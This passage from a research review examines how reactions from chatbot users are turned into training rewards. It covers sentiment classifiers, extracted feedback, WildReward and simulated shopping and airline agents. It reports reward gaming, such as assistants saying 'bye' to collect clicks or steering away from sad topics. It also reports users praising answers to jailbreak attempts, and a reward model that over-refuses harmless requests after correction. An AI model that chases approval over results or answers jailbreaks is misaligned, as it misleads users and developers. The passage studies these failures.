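Pang and colleagues tested whether the reward models still helped by comparing the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies in 200 conversations. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They preferred the reply chosen by the non-negative rule in 37.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 29%, with ties in the rest. This 8.5-point lead had a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. The positive rule led by 6.5 points, which was not significant. The two leads are too close to show that accepting neutral messages is better.

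Pang and colleagues also tried other signals, such as whether the user replied. They used a language model to check the system's replies for several kinds of behaviour, and its answers matched their own more than 90% of the time.

| Signal in the user's next message | Lead over BlenderBot (points) | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
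| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Non-negative, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads for joy and for 20 words were significant at the 5% level. The crowdworkers' instructions defined a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which may have helped the sentiment rules somewhat. A reward for pleasant reactions could make replies friendlier without making them more sensible.

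### Side effects of optimising for positive replies

Selecting for positive sentiment had some welcome side effects. When Pang and colleagues selected replies that were likely to get any answer, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because provocation keeps people typing. When they selected for positive sentiment, that share fell to 9.5%, and the share of unfriendly replies fell from 9% to 6%. This is a good reason for a developer to prefer sentiment to conversation length as a proxy. A signal's lead is not enough to judge it by, since the 20-word rule had the largest lead but increased unfriendliness.

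The increase in questions is harder to attribute to sentiment. The share of replies that sought information rose from 32.5% to 60% under the non-negative rule, but it rose to 56% with the five-word minimum alone, and only to 41% when positive sentiment was also required. The length requirement may therefore have caused most of the increase, since a question easily draws an answer of at least five words. Controversial replies, however, became less common only when the rule included sentiment.

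The share of off-topic replies that sought information rose from 3% to 8% under the non-negative rule. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may be a way to keep the user engaged. In a booking system, extra questions can be useful. Feng and colleagues found clarifying questions in 72.7% of LUSTER's conversations with people, compared with 53.1% for the version trained only by imitation. They see these questions as a way to find out what the user wants before going ahead, though they also found cases of excessive clarification.

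LUSTER also ended 22.2% of conversations warmly, instead of 10.2%. This resembles Han and colleagues' live test, in which Meta's assistant learned to say "bye" because this got more clicks on the heart button. Both systems could please people at the end of a conversation without helping them more.

Pang and colleagues did not redeploy their modified chatbot, so they could not see how users would respond to it over time. Their method also optimised only mildly, since the reward model had to choose among 20 replies BlenderBot had already produced. They warn that reinforcement learning with such imperfect classifiers may need safeguards against reward gaming, the theoretical problem of optimising a flawed proxy.

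Pang and colleagues also worry that a chatbot that avoids controversial replies may discourage people from expressing anger about an injustice or talking about something bad that has happened to them. They did not test this, but the labelling rules make it plausible. If a user mentions a death in the family and the chatbot asks about it kindly, the user's answer will probably be sad, and the classifier will label it negative. If the chatbot changed the subject to holiday plans instead, the answer might be happier, so the reward model would learn to score that reply higher.

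## What user reactions mean in real conversation logs

Pang and colleagues' classifier scored the tone of 3.1 million messages to BlenderBot. To understand such messages, someone has to read them alongside the replies that prompted them, as researchers have since done for several logs of conversations with chat assistants. Much of the feedback they found is matter-of-fact, such as a repeated request, a correction or a question.

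### Complaints without negative words

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the assistant's last reply, and divides it into praise and four kinds of negative feedback. One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Removing conversations that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback. The examples in the table are invented.

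| Kind of feedback | What the user does | Cases | Unemotional example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | 37 | "Book the clinic for Friday the 16th." |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have contained | 24 | "Which Friday is that?" |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | Says what is wrong and how to fix it | 18 | "I meant the Friday after this one." |
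| Pointing out an error, without a correction | Says only that the reply is wrong | 13 | "That isn't the date I asked for." |
| Praise | Confirms that the reply was good, or says thanks | 9 | "That's the date I asked for." |

A word list would find little to score in any of these examples. Rephrasing and clarification make up 61 of the 101 cases, and users can do either without evaluating anything. The counts record what users did, not how they sounded, so some of the 37 repeated requests may have been furious. But a calm one would get a neutral label and a reward of 0, even though it follows a failure. It contains no sentiment to detect, unlike the sarcastic posts in the benchmarks, which express theirs in words that mean the opposite. A reader could recognize it as a complaint only by seeing the earlier request.

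In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked at what customers of a Chinese online shop did after its dialogue system misunderstood them. About 64% simply supplied more information, 17% switched to a human agent and 10% left. Most of these failures therefore led to a message that a sentiment classifier could easily label neutral.

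A request for clarification may not be a complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count it as negative but place it between praise and the other categories, because the reply was at least on the right track. A pipeline that gives every negative label a reward of −1 would penalize a reply that prompted "Which Friday is that?" as heavily as one that prompted "That isn't the date I asked for."

### How rare praise is

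Only 9 of the 101 pieces of feedback were positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because correcting a model helps users get what they want, while thanking it doesn't.

Larger logs have a similar imbalance. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a log of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models, and used the language model gpt-oss-120b to label each follow-up message. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) used one of the team's own models to label conversations between Alibaba's software engineers and a coding assistant. The last column applies the usual conversion of +1, 0 and −1 to both papers' percentages.

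| Log | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 17% | 82% | 1% | −0.16 |
| Coding assistant | 20.0% | 76.6% | 3.5% | −0.17 |

In Bignold and colleagues' driving game, by contrast, most feedback was positive. The trainers had agreed to judge each step, whereas people using an assistant for their own purposes mostly comment when something is wrong. Frequent praise could keep a learner going in circles, but if most feedback is negative, a system that plans ahead might gain by ending the conversation early.

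Because both averages are below zero, an algorithm that subtracts the expected reward would reinforce any reply that the user did not judge. This may often be right for the coding assistant, since the Qwen Team observed that engineers usually went straight to the next requirement when the assistant had done its job. It would often be wrong for the shop's customers, whose neutral-sounding messages included attempts to repair a misunderstanding. Peng and colleagues inspected a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. The other 14% were follow-up questions about that reply, which could mean that the user was interested or that the reply had left something out.

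### What counts as a verdict

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) applied Don-Yehiya and colleagues' categories to whole conversations. They labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 conversations, later dropping one conversation because of a faulty label. Of the 109, 75 came from the LMSYS collection and already had feedback labels, so they can't be used to estimate how common feedback is. The other 34 were a random sample from WildChat.

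In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second turns contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onwards. Peng and colleagues' model labelled only 18% of follow-ups from the same log as positive or negative. The samples differ, and 34 conversations are few, but chance can hardly explain a gap this large. The two groups counted different things. Liu and colleagues included implicit feedback such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which implies that the plot did not fully satisfy the user. Peng and colleagues told their model to label a follow-up neutral unless it contained a clear positive or negative cue.

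Under the Qwen Team's rules, "Add a 'remember me' feature" is neutral if the assistant has just finished building a login page and the user is moving to the next item. Other pipelines, such as those of Pang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, may treat the message as approval. The same request can therefore receive a reward of −1, 0 or +1, or be dropped from the data, even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Since most messages in a conversation are follow-ups of some sort, the choice of rule may affect the rewards more than the classifier's accuracy does.

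People who share a definition of feedback agree fairly well on what counts as feedback. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.74 with three labels (positive, negative and no feedback), 0.70 when they only decided whether a turn contained feedback, and 0.60 when they also chose between the four negative categories. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators reached 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback. These figures measure whether annotators understood a message in the same way, not whether they understood it as the writer meant it, because annotators of a public log cannot ask the writer.

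### Finding feedback automatically

A developer with millions of conversations needs a program to read them. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each whole conversation, with instructions and some labelled examples. It chose the correct label out of three for 55.4% of turns.

Deciding only whether a turn contained feedback should have been easier, but accuracy on that task was 41.6%. Merging two labels cannot make a right answer wrong, so this figure and the earlier one cannot both come from the same answers. Of the turns the model marked as feedback, 61.1% contained it (the model's *precision*), and the model found 35.9% of all the turns that did (its *recall*). These three figures imply that about two thirds of the turns contained feedback. Labeling every turn as feedback would therefore have raised both accuracy and precision to about 67%.

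The model did better in a simpler test, where each example had only a request, a reply and a reaction, and the reaction always included feedback. It recognised 69.2% of the reactions as feedback and chose the correct one of the three labels for 60.2% of them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had similar trouble with Mixtral, an open model they instructed to quote each passage of feedback and name its category. Of the 134 passages it produced, 58 matched the human annotations, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. None of the matching passages had praise labelled as criticism, or criticism as praise. The model mainly erred in detecting whether a message contained feedback at all, which a program must do in order to abstain.

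Some of the errors were arguable. One user asked the assistant how it worked, received a general answer, and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new question. Mixtral's confidence scores did not help filter out the doubtful cases, since it gave more than 96% of them the top score of 5.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the categories and asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, on a scale from 1 to 5, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched a human annotation. It often picked the user's opening request, which comes before any reply and so cannot be a reaction to one. Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini are small, old models, and current ones would probably avoid that mistake. Still, asking a language model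 about satisfaction does not by itself solve the problems of sentiment classification, because the developer also has to define what counts as evidence.

These imperfect labels were still somewhat useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole LMSYS collection, with about 15 negative ones for every positive. They trained Mistral 7B, a language model without chat training, to imitate 8,448 replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred its answers to the original model's in 77% of comparisons.

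Training on randomly chosen chat replies produced most of the gain from training on praised ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on praised replies won 78% of comparisons with the untrained model, and the model trained on random replies won 75%. With two other automatic judges, the advantage of praised replies over random ones was 6 and 4 percentage points. Adding negative examples raised the win rates by another 1 to 4 points. Liu and colleagues found mixed results with a similar method.

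### Ratings of satisfaction

Some researchers have asked annotators to rate the user's satisfaction directly instead of looking for feedback. Sun and colleagues collected such ratings for 6,800 dialogues about shopping, bookings and films. Annotators rated each exchange from 1 (the system failed to understand the request) to 5 (it met the request completely and efficiently). They did this before reading the user's next message, so the ratings reflect how well the system seemed to serve the user, not what the user said about it. After the researchers removed annotators whose ratings were out of line with the others', agreement was 0.574 on a version of kappa for several raters.

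Sun and colleagues kept only dialogues in which a classifier detected a negative emotion such as anger or sadness. Even so, annotators gave the middle rating to 83% of the user turns in the shop's log. One angry message is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a conversation, and a developer who labels every reply in a conversation with a single emotion would penalize many ordinary replies.

Annotators also disagree about what makes a good conversation. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had five people rate each of 40 conversations about film recommendations from 1 to 5. A majority considered the recommender's performance satisfactory in 26 conversations, and a majority did not in 6. The researchers classed the remaining 8 as subjective because the annotators were so divided. Agreement was only 0.412. Both speakers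 in these conversations were people, so odd machine replies did not cause the disagreement.

Siro and colleagues also asked about separate aspects of each conversation. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.79 with whether the seeker accepted a suggestion, and the same correlation with whether the recommender got the seeker interested in an unfamiliar film. Its correlation with efficiency, meaning a suitable suggestion within three exchanges, was 0.59. About 64% of the inefficient conversations were still rated satisfactory overall, and some annotators explained that a good suggestion at the end had made up for earlier failures. Of the replies rated irrelevant, 43% were in satisfactory conversations, so rewarding every reply in a conversation that ended well would also reinforce many irrelevant ones.

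A reward based on satisfaction depends on an earlier decision about which aspect of satisfaction matters most. If one user values speed and another enjoys being introduced to new films, the same reply can deserve different rewards, and a single number doesn't show why.

### When users are pleased and the developer is not

Liu and colleagues found that, in both WildChat and LMSYS, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of toxicity than randomly chosen requests. When they read some of the praised exchanges, they found users praising the assistant for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. Many of these requests in LMSYS were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue.

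In this case, the developer has good reason not to reward the answer even if the classifier labels the sentiment correctly, the user means the praise, and the answer is just what they wanted. The user's and developer's interests conflict, so neither a better classifier nor better evidence of the true outcome would solve the problem. Praise still has some value in general. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality on average than the others, which suggests that many users were thanking the assistant for good answers to demanding questions.

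The opposite problem occurs when an assistant correctly refuses a harmful request and the user complains. Refusals were rare in both logs, at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. But Peng and colleagues found in experiments that a few such complaints can greatly affect a reward model.

They used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals and corrected about 572 labels, or about 0.3% of their training data. They then tested whether the reward model preferred refusals to harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

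| Training labels | Prefers refusal of a harmful request | Prefers answer to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Without the corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| With the corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model scored answering above refusing for almost any request. The corrected labels fixed most of this, but the model then scored refusals too highly. Complaints about refusals probably had so much influence because the data contained little other evidence about when to refuse.

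### From reactions to an ordered scale

The corrections were one step in the construction of WildReward, a reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on reactions from WildChat. Instead of three labels they used five levels:

1. explicit rejection
2. correction of an error
3. neutral or unclear
4. positive engagement, such as an enthusiastic follow-up question
5. explicit satisfaction

They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and closely resembled it in meaning, and they discarded the other neutral messages. This added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. In a check of 20 examples, 90% supported the assumption that a reply close to a praised one on the same subject was also good. The rule could fail when a user repeats a request without complaint and then says thanks for the second attempt, because the failed first attempt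 might also be labelled positive.

When the user's message was unclear, the labelling instructions also allowed gpt-oss-120b to use its own assessment of the assistant's reply. It could then change the label from neutral to "positive engagement" for a good reply or "rejection" for a poor one. Some labels may therefore reflect one language model's assessment of another's reply rather than the user's reaction.

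The final collection had about 186,000 examples, and the figures imply that roughly 29% of them were positive. In the preliminary sample, only one in 18 clear verdicts was positive. The difference must come largely from treating engagement as approval and from recovering neutral cases.

With the neutral level gone, four remained, which Peng and colleagues numbered from 1 to 4. For each reply, the reward model estimates the probability that the reaction lies above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is

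R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. With training on the order of the levels, the developer doesn't have to assume, for example, that a correction is exactly halfway between a rejection and an enthusiastic question.

WildReward did well on some standard tests of reward models, most of which measure how often a model picks the better of two answers. The table compares the scores of its larger version, which has 8 billion parameters, to the best score among eight conventional reward models.

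| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward led on two of the seven benchmarks, both of which depend on factual accuracy. One of them, the hard version of RM-Bench, tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style and choose the accurate answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers, which would teach the reward model not to favour answers for their length. This result is encouraging for feedback from ordinary conversation, but it may be partly due to WildReward's starting model, Qwen3, which is newer than those behind most of its rivals, and to gpt-oss-120b's own judgements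 of quality.

Drawing on more users seems to have improved the reward models. When the same number of examples came from ten times as many people, the models were consistently better.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a chat model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model generated eight replies to each request, and the researchers trained it to prefer the reply with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the replies. The gains included improvements in mathematics and following instructions, so the model had learned more than how to sound agreeable.

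### Separating the verdict from its fairness

The Qwen Team's labelling instructions come closest to the distinction between what a user meant and whether the work was any good. For every message from an engineer, a language model recorded a polarity, which it had to take only from what the user said about the assistant's previous turn. In a separate field, called "user_fairness", it recorded whether that verdict was reasonable. It also noted its confidence, the words that supported the label and, for complaints, the reason. These are some of the examples in the instructions:

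| Situation | User's message | Polarity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has run the assistant's code | "ReferenceError: Cannot access 'form' before initialization" | Negative | Reasonable |
| The assistant has asked for the error details | "The error message is: TypeError: Cannot read property 'map' of undefined" | Neutral | Reasonable |
| The assistant has finished a test | "Okay, next let's test Scenario B." | Neutral | Reasonable |
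| Another program has locked a file | "This is ridiculous—you can't even read a file?" | Negative | Unreasonable |
| The assistant's function will never stop running | "Looks fine, let's continue to the next step." | Positive | Unreasonable |

The two error messages sound alike, but in context one reports a failure and the other answers a question. In the last row, the user sincerely approves of broken code. A sentiment classifier would classify the remark correctly and still produce a false accept, but the developer can use the fairness field to exclude it.

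The language model rated 98.9% of the engineers' verdicts as reasonable and flagged about 0.8% of the complaints as unfair blame. But its transcript contained only summaries of the assistant's tool calls, so the model could easily miss a fault that the engineer had missed. The Qwen Team also reports that 60.8% of the rounds in failed conversations were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. This does not independently confirm the labels, because the same model labeled both the rounds and the conversation outcomes in the same answer.

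*The Verification Horizon* describes a developer that labels its users' reactions for training, not just for monitoring. A misread complaint can therefore affect how the model is updated, rather than only distorting a chart. The users were the company's own senior engineers, so the case does not show that the company also trains on reactions from the public.

The baseline model was trained to imitate every reply in the log, regardless of its label, and solved 41.8% of the problems in three tests of repairing real software. Leaving out the replies that users rejected lowered this to 37.2%, and giving them half weight lowered it to 35.1%. Only a slight reduction in their weight, to 0.8, helped, raising the score to 44.4%. A rejected reply may still contain many sensible steps, so removing these replies apparently deprived the model of useful examples.

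A method based on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) had the best score on all five tests, although on one it beat the simple reweighting by only 0.4 points. It makes approved replies more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and still trains the model to imitate the neutral ones. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the software-repair tests, the success rate rose from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8%. On an internal test it rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

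*The Verification Horizon* reports that reducing the weight of negative labels in the KTO method lowered performance. The model learned from whole replies to coding requests, and about six times as many of these replies drew complaints as praise. In Chen and colleagues' figure-naming game, by contrast, negative labels made the results worse.

The tests measured whether the software worked, so the gains cannot come just from pleasing the engineers. The engineers' reactions were also unusually informative. The language model attributed 56.6% of their complaints to errors in carrying out the task, many of which had become obvious when the engineer ran the code. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a contract has no equally quick way to discover that the summary omits a clause, and may well thank the assistant despite the error.

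## Simulations that compare reactions with the true outcome

Someone reading a conversation log can see that a user thanked the assistant, but usually not whether the assistant did the job. A simulation can record both. If the task is to buy a pair of shoes, the program records which pair the assistant bought, so a researcher can check every reward derived from the user's words against the purchase. The drawback is that the user is usually a program too, so its reactions depend on how someone designed it.

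### Rewards from the text of a game

In an early experiment, Deshpande and Fleisig (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, used text-based cooking games, where the player types commands to find ingredients and prepare a meal. Such games award points for only a few important steps, so a learning program gets little guidance in between. To fill the gaps, they scored the sentiment of the text that the game displayed and added it to the points:

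total reward = game reward + 0.1 × polarity

They kept the weight at 0.1 because with a larger one the program could get enough reward from cheerful descriptions to neglect the recipe. In the better-performing version, they set any polarity between −0.7 and 0.7 to 0, so doubtful cases did not affect the reward.

Without sentiment, the program's best score was 3.0. With BERT as the classifier, it rose to 4.1 after training on film reviews and 5.0 after training on transcripts of won and lost games. Two naive Bayes classifiers lowered it to 0.3. When the program earned points only for finishing the game, no version scored above 0.3, so sentiment helped only when added to a reward for real progress. These results come from ten games and come without margins of error.

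The text in this experiment came from the game, not from a user. Deshpande and Fleisig also trained BERT on the banter of people playing other text games together online, but the best score stayed at 3.0. The sentiment of the banter predicted success poorly. Over the last 100 turns, the average positive-sentiment score was 0.733 in won games and 0.693 in lost ones.

### An assistant retrained every night

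In the single-author preprint *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when an assistant repeatedly learns from users' reactions to its work. The assistant was Qwen3, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store with 1,000 products. Each day it attempted 30 requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts to accept, and overnight the assistant trained mainly by imitating the accepted ones.

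WebShop scores a purchase from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counted anything below 0.5 as a failure. Kongsilp also regularly tested the assistant on 50 requests it never trained on, scoring it from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared judges over 14 days, with five runs per judge (one run crashed).

| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Average exam score on day 14 |
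|---|---|
| WebShop's own score (the true outcome) | 63.2 |
| A rule that knew the user's intended verdict | 41.6 |
| The assistant itself | 27.0 |
| The assistant itself, given the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

When the assistant judged itself, it improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain. Five runs of the version that also had the user's words continued for a year and ended at an average of 5, while a single run trained on the true outcome ended at 61. The rule that had access to the intended verdict accepted no failures but yielded at most seven attempts per run to learn from, and its runs ended between 14 and 61.

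The assistant learned a narrow skill, which was to buy something within its 15 permitted steps. Before training, it bought something in 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. A run that "collapsed" had stopped buying things. Subtler skills might be harder to learn from a handful of examples, or harder to lose.

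### A separate reader of reactions

As an alternative to self-judgement, Kongsilp trained a second copy of the small model to judge attempts from users' reactions. This copy received the request, the user's next move (such as leaving or repeating the request) and the user's words, but no information about the purchase. It gave one of five labels: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for one part wrong, 0 for wrong, and "null" for unclear. It is more specialised than a stock sentiment classifier because it scores satisfaction with the attempt and can abstain.

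The assistant trained on attempts that scored 100 or 80, giving half weight to those that scored 80. After a score of 20 or 0, it tried again and trained on the second attempt if the reader accepted the user's reaction to it. It did not train after a null score.

The first version of the reader learned mostly from WildReward's labelled reactions. It gave a verdict on 66% of held-out reactions of the same kind, and 94% of those verdicts were in the right direction. Kongsilp tried it with a simulated user who spoke plainly, with one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome, and stayed silent 20% of the time. After 14 days, its runs averaged 39.7, compared with 62.0 for the true outcome and 16.1 for self-judgement with the user's words. One run ended at 6, and with five runs per judge, the lead over self-judgement could be due to chance.

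The simulated user never thanked the assistant for a failure. When Kongsilp tested the scoring model on the remarks "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" and "I guess that'll do", it gave both attempts a score of 100 with a confidence above 0.9.

### Thanks for trying

For the second version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled about 111,000 reactions from public conversation datasets. It also wrote and labelled 4,728 difficult ones, including sarcastic and politely unhappy remarks. The small reader learned to reproduce these labels. Kongsilp then set the reader's confidence threshold so that it would accept no more than 3% of the reactions that Qwen3-32B had labelled negative.

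The new simulated user was more lifelike. If the assistant bought nothing, the user typically gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, worded the reactions to suit a personality such as "polite" or "blunt".

In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The sentiment classifier scored the attempt 100, with a confidence of 0.92, and that night the assistant was trained to imitate the failed attempt.

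After learning from one to three such attempts on the first night, three of the five runs saw their exam scores fall to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recover. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the 62 reached by runs trained on the true outcome.

Kongsilp's figures may explain why the first night was so risky. If the untrained assistant bought something for about one request in five, as in the exams, it bought nothing for about 24 of the day's 30 requests. About 12 of those users would have given up. The reader later accepted 15.8% of a sample of give-ups and polite complaints. At that rate, it would have made about two false accepts on the first day. The 3% limit offered little protection because it applied to the teacher's mixture of negative reactions, not to the polite ones this user produced.

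Runs that used any version of the reader learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so one or two failures could make up much of the training. An assistant that has learned not to buy then fails more often, so users have more occasions to thank it for trying. In the three collapsed runs, 96% to 100% of the attempts the assistant learned from were failures.

Across 97 runs on WebShop, Kongsilp found that the larger the share of failures among the accepted attempts, the lower the final exam score on day 14, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a collapsed assistant produces almost nothing but failures to learn from.

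The first night gives cleaner evidence because all runs start at about the same level. Of 20 runs with one of the readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one that never accepted anything ended at 6. The 20 runs include all three versions of the reader, so some of the difference may come from what a more lenient version accepted on later nights.

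### Asking first whether there is a verdict

In the third version, the reader first decides whether the reaction contains a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, reluctant acceptance, silence, thanks for the effort and moving on without comment do not count as clear. The reader scores the attempt only if there is a clear verdict. Each of these two judgments must also pass its own confidence threshold.

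Kongsilp had the second and third versions read the same 2,622 reactions from the earlier runs.

| Kind of reaction | Second version accepts | Third version accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Give-ups and polite complaints | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Everything except praise and acceptance | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Plain acceptance, such as "ok, thanks" | 70% | 59% |

The improvement on polite failures is large, but Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the second one fail. The teacher's new labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's reply, and the test reactions came from the same simulated user. The test therefore shows that the repair worked on a known fault, but it is weaker evidence that the repair would work on kinds of politeness Kongsilp had not thought of.

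The teacher itself was unreliable on difficult remarks. Even under the new guide, it labelled as approval half of the sarcastic reactions and half of the politely unhappy ones that it had written, along with a quarter of the reluctant acceptances and 16% of the warm thanks for trying. Some of these remarks may have been written too badly for any reader to recognise the intended verdict. But a developer who uses a large model to label training data for a small one can't assume that the labels are right. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, is small compared with today's leading models, which may do better.

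In a new set of runs, four of the five that used the third version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while runs trained on the true outcome scored 62 to 63. The fifth collapsed to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. At a false-accept rate of 1%, a run with a dozen give-ups has about a one in nine chance of at least one such error, so one collapse in five runs is not very surprising.

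### The cost of abstaining

Kongsilp extended these runs to 60 days. The four that had done well fell to 36–44 by day 30 and to 9–22 by day 60, about the level of self-judgement. Runs trained on the true outcome stayed at about 62. Yet only 2% to 10% of the accepted attempts in the declining runs were failures.

A shortage of examples is the obvious possible explanation. The third version accepted about two attempts a day, while the true outcome supplied 20 or 21 examples. It identified only 10% to 13% of the assistant's successes. The reader's caution was only part of the reason, because the simulated user often expressed no approval. After a perfect purchase, the user typically said nothing or moved on 40% of the time. After a partly right purchase, which could still count as a success, the user was more likely to ask for a change than to accept.

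Kongsilp did not test whether scarcity caused the decline. Runs with the first reader had learned from even fewer attempts without a similar decline, but they lasted only 14 days. A run trained on the true outcome but limited to two attempts a day would help show whether it did. With every judge except the true outcome, the assistant also made second attempts and trained on pairs of failed and corrected attempts, which may have affected the result.

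Chen and colleagues could tolerate noisier labels in their figure-naming game because speakers rarely approved of a wrong selection. With Kongsilp's polite shoppers, a developer who lowered the threshold to get more examples would also include more in which a shopper gave thanks after a failure.

### How realistic the simulated users are

The number of collapsed runs depends on how often users politely give up, a rate that Kongsilp chose. Other simulations leave out such reactions. For some tasks in *MemoryBench* (2025), a test of how well language models learn from feedback, the simulated satisfaction score is based directly on whether the answer was correct. Simulated users in those tasks cannot be satisfied with a wrong answer, so the tasks could not have exposed the fault in the second reader.

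A simulated user can also approve work too easily. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a request for a YouTube channel package with a name, description, logo and banner. The same simulated user gave similar approval whether an assistant delivered files or only prompts.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 service tasks. GPT-4o, one of the simulated users, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for the people. Simulated users also made fewer accusations. Real users might therefore be less polite when they give up than Kongsilp's simulated users were, although some of those had blunt personalities. If so, the second reader's fault would be less damaging.

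### Users who cannot see the outcome

Kongsilp's shopper always knew what the assistant had bought. Kongsilp then tried the third reader on a harder test, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The assistant changes bookings and orders in a database, and a program checks the final result. The customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation.

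Before any training, the reader accepted 34 out of 292 conversations, and 20 of those 34 were failures. For the shop, it accepted 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures, so approval was still evidence of success. For the airline, it accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so approval was evidence against success. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require the assistant to refuse the request, and customers are unlikely to praise a refusal.

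Kongsilp then trained assistants of two sizes for 30 days on only airline and shop tasks, with three runs for each combination of size and judge. The table gives the share of exam tasks completed before and after training.

| Assistant and judge | Airline | Shop | Telephone company | Accepted conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
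| 1.7 billion parameters, reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 100% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 20% |

For both sizes of assistant, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Many of the customers were sincerely grateful. One asked the assistant to cancel all upcoming flights and, although it failed to do so, replied, "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide." The reader scored this 100 with a confidence of 0.99. This labelling error came from the user's own mistake, which is one of the three sources of such errors.

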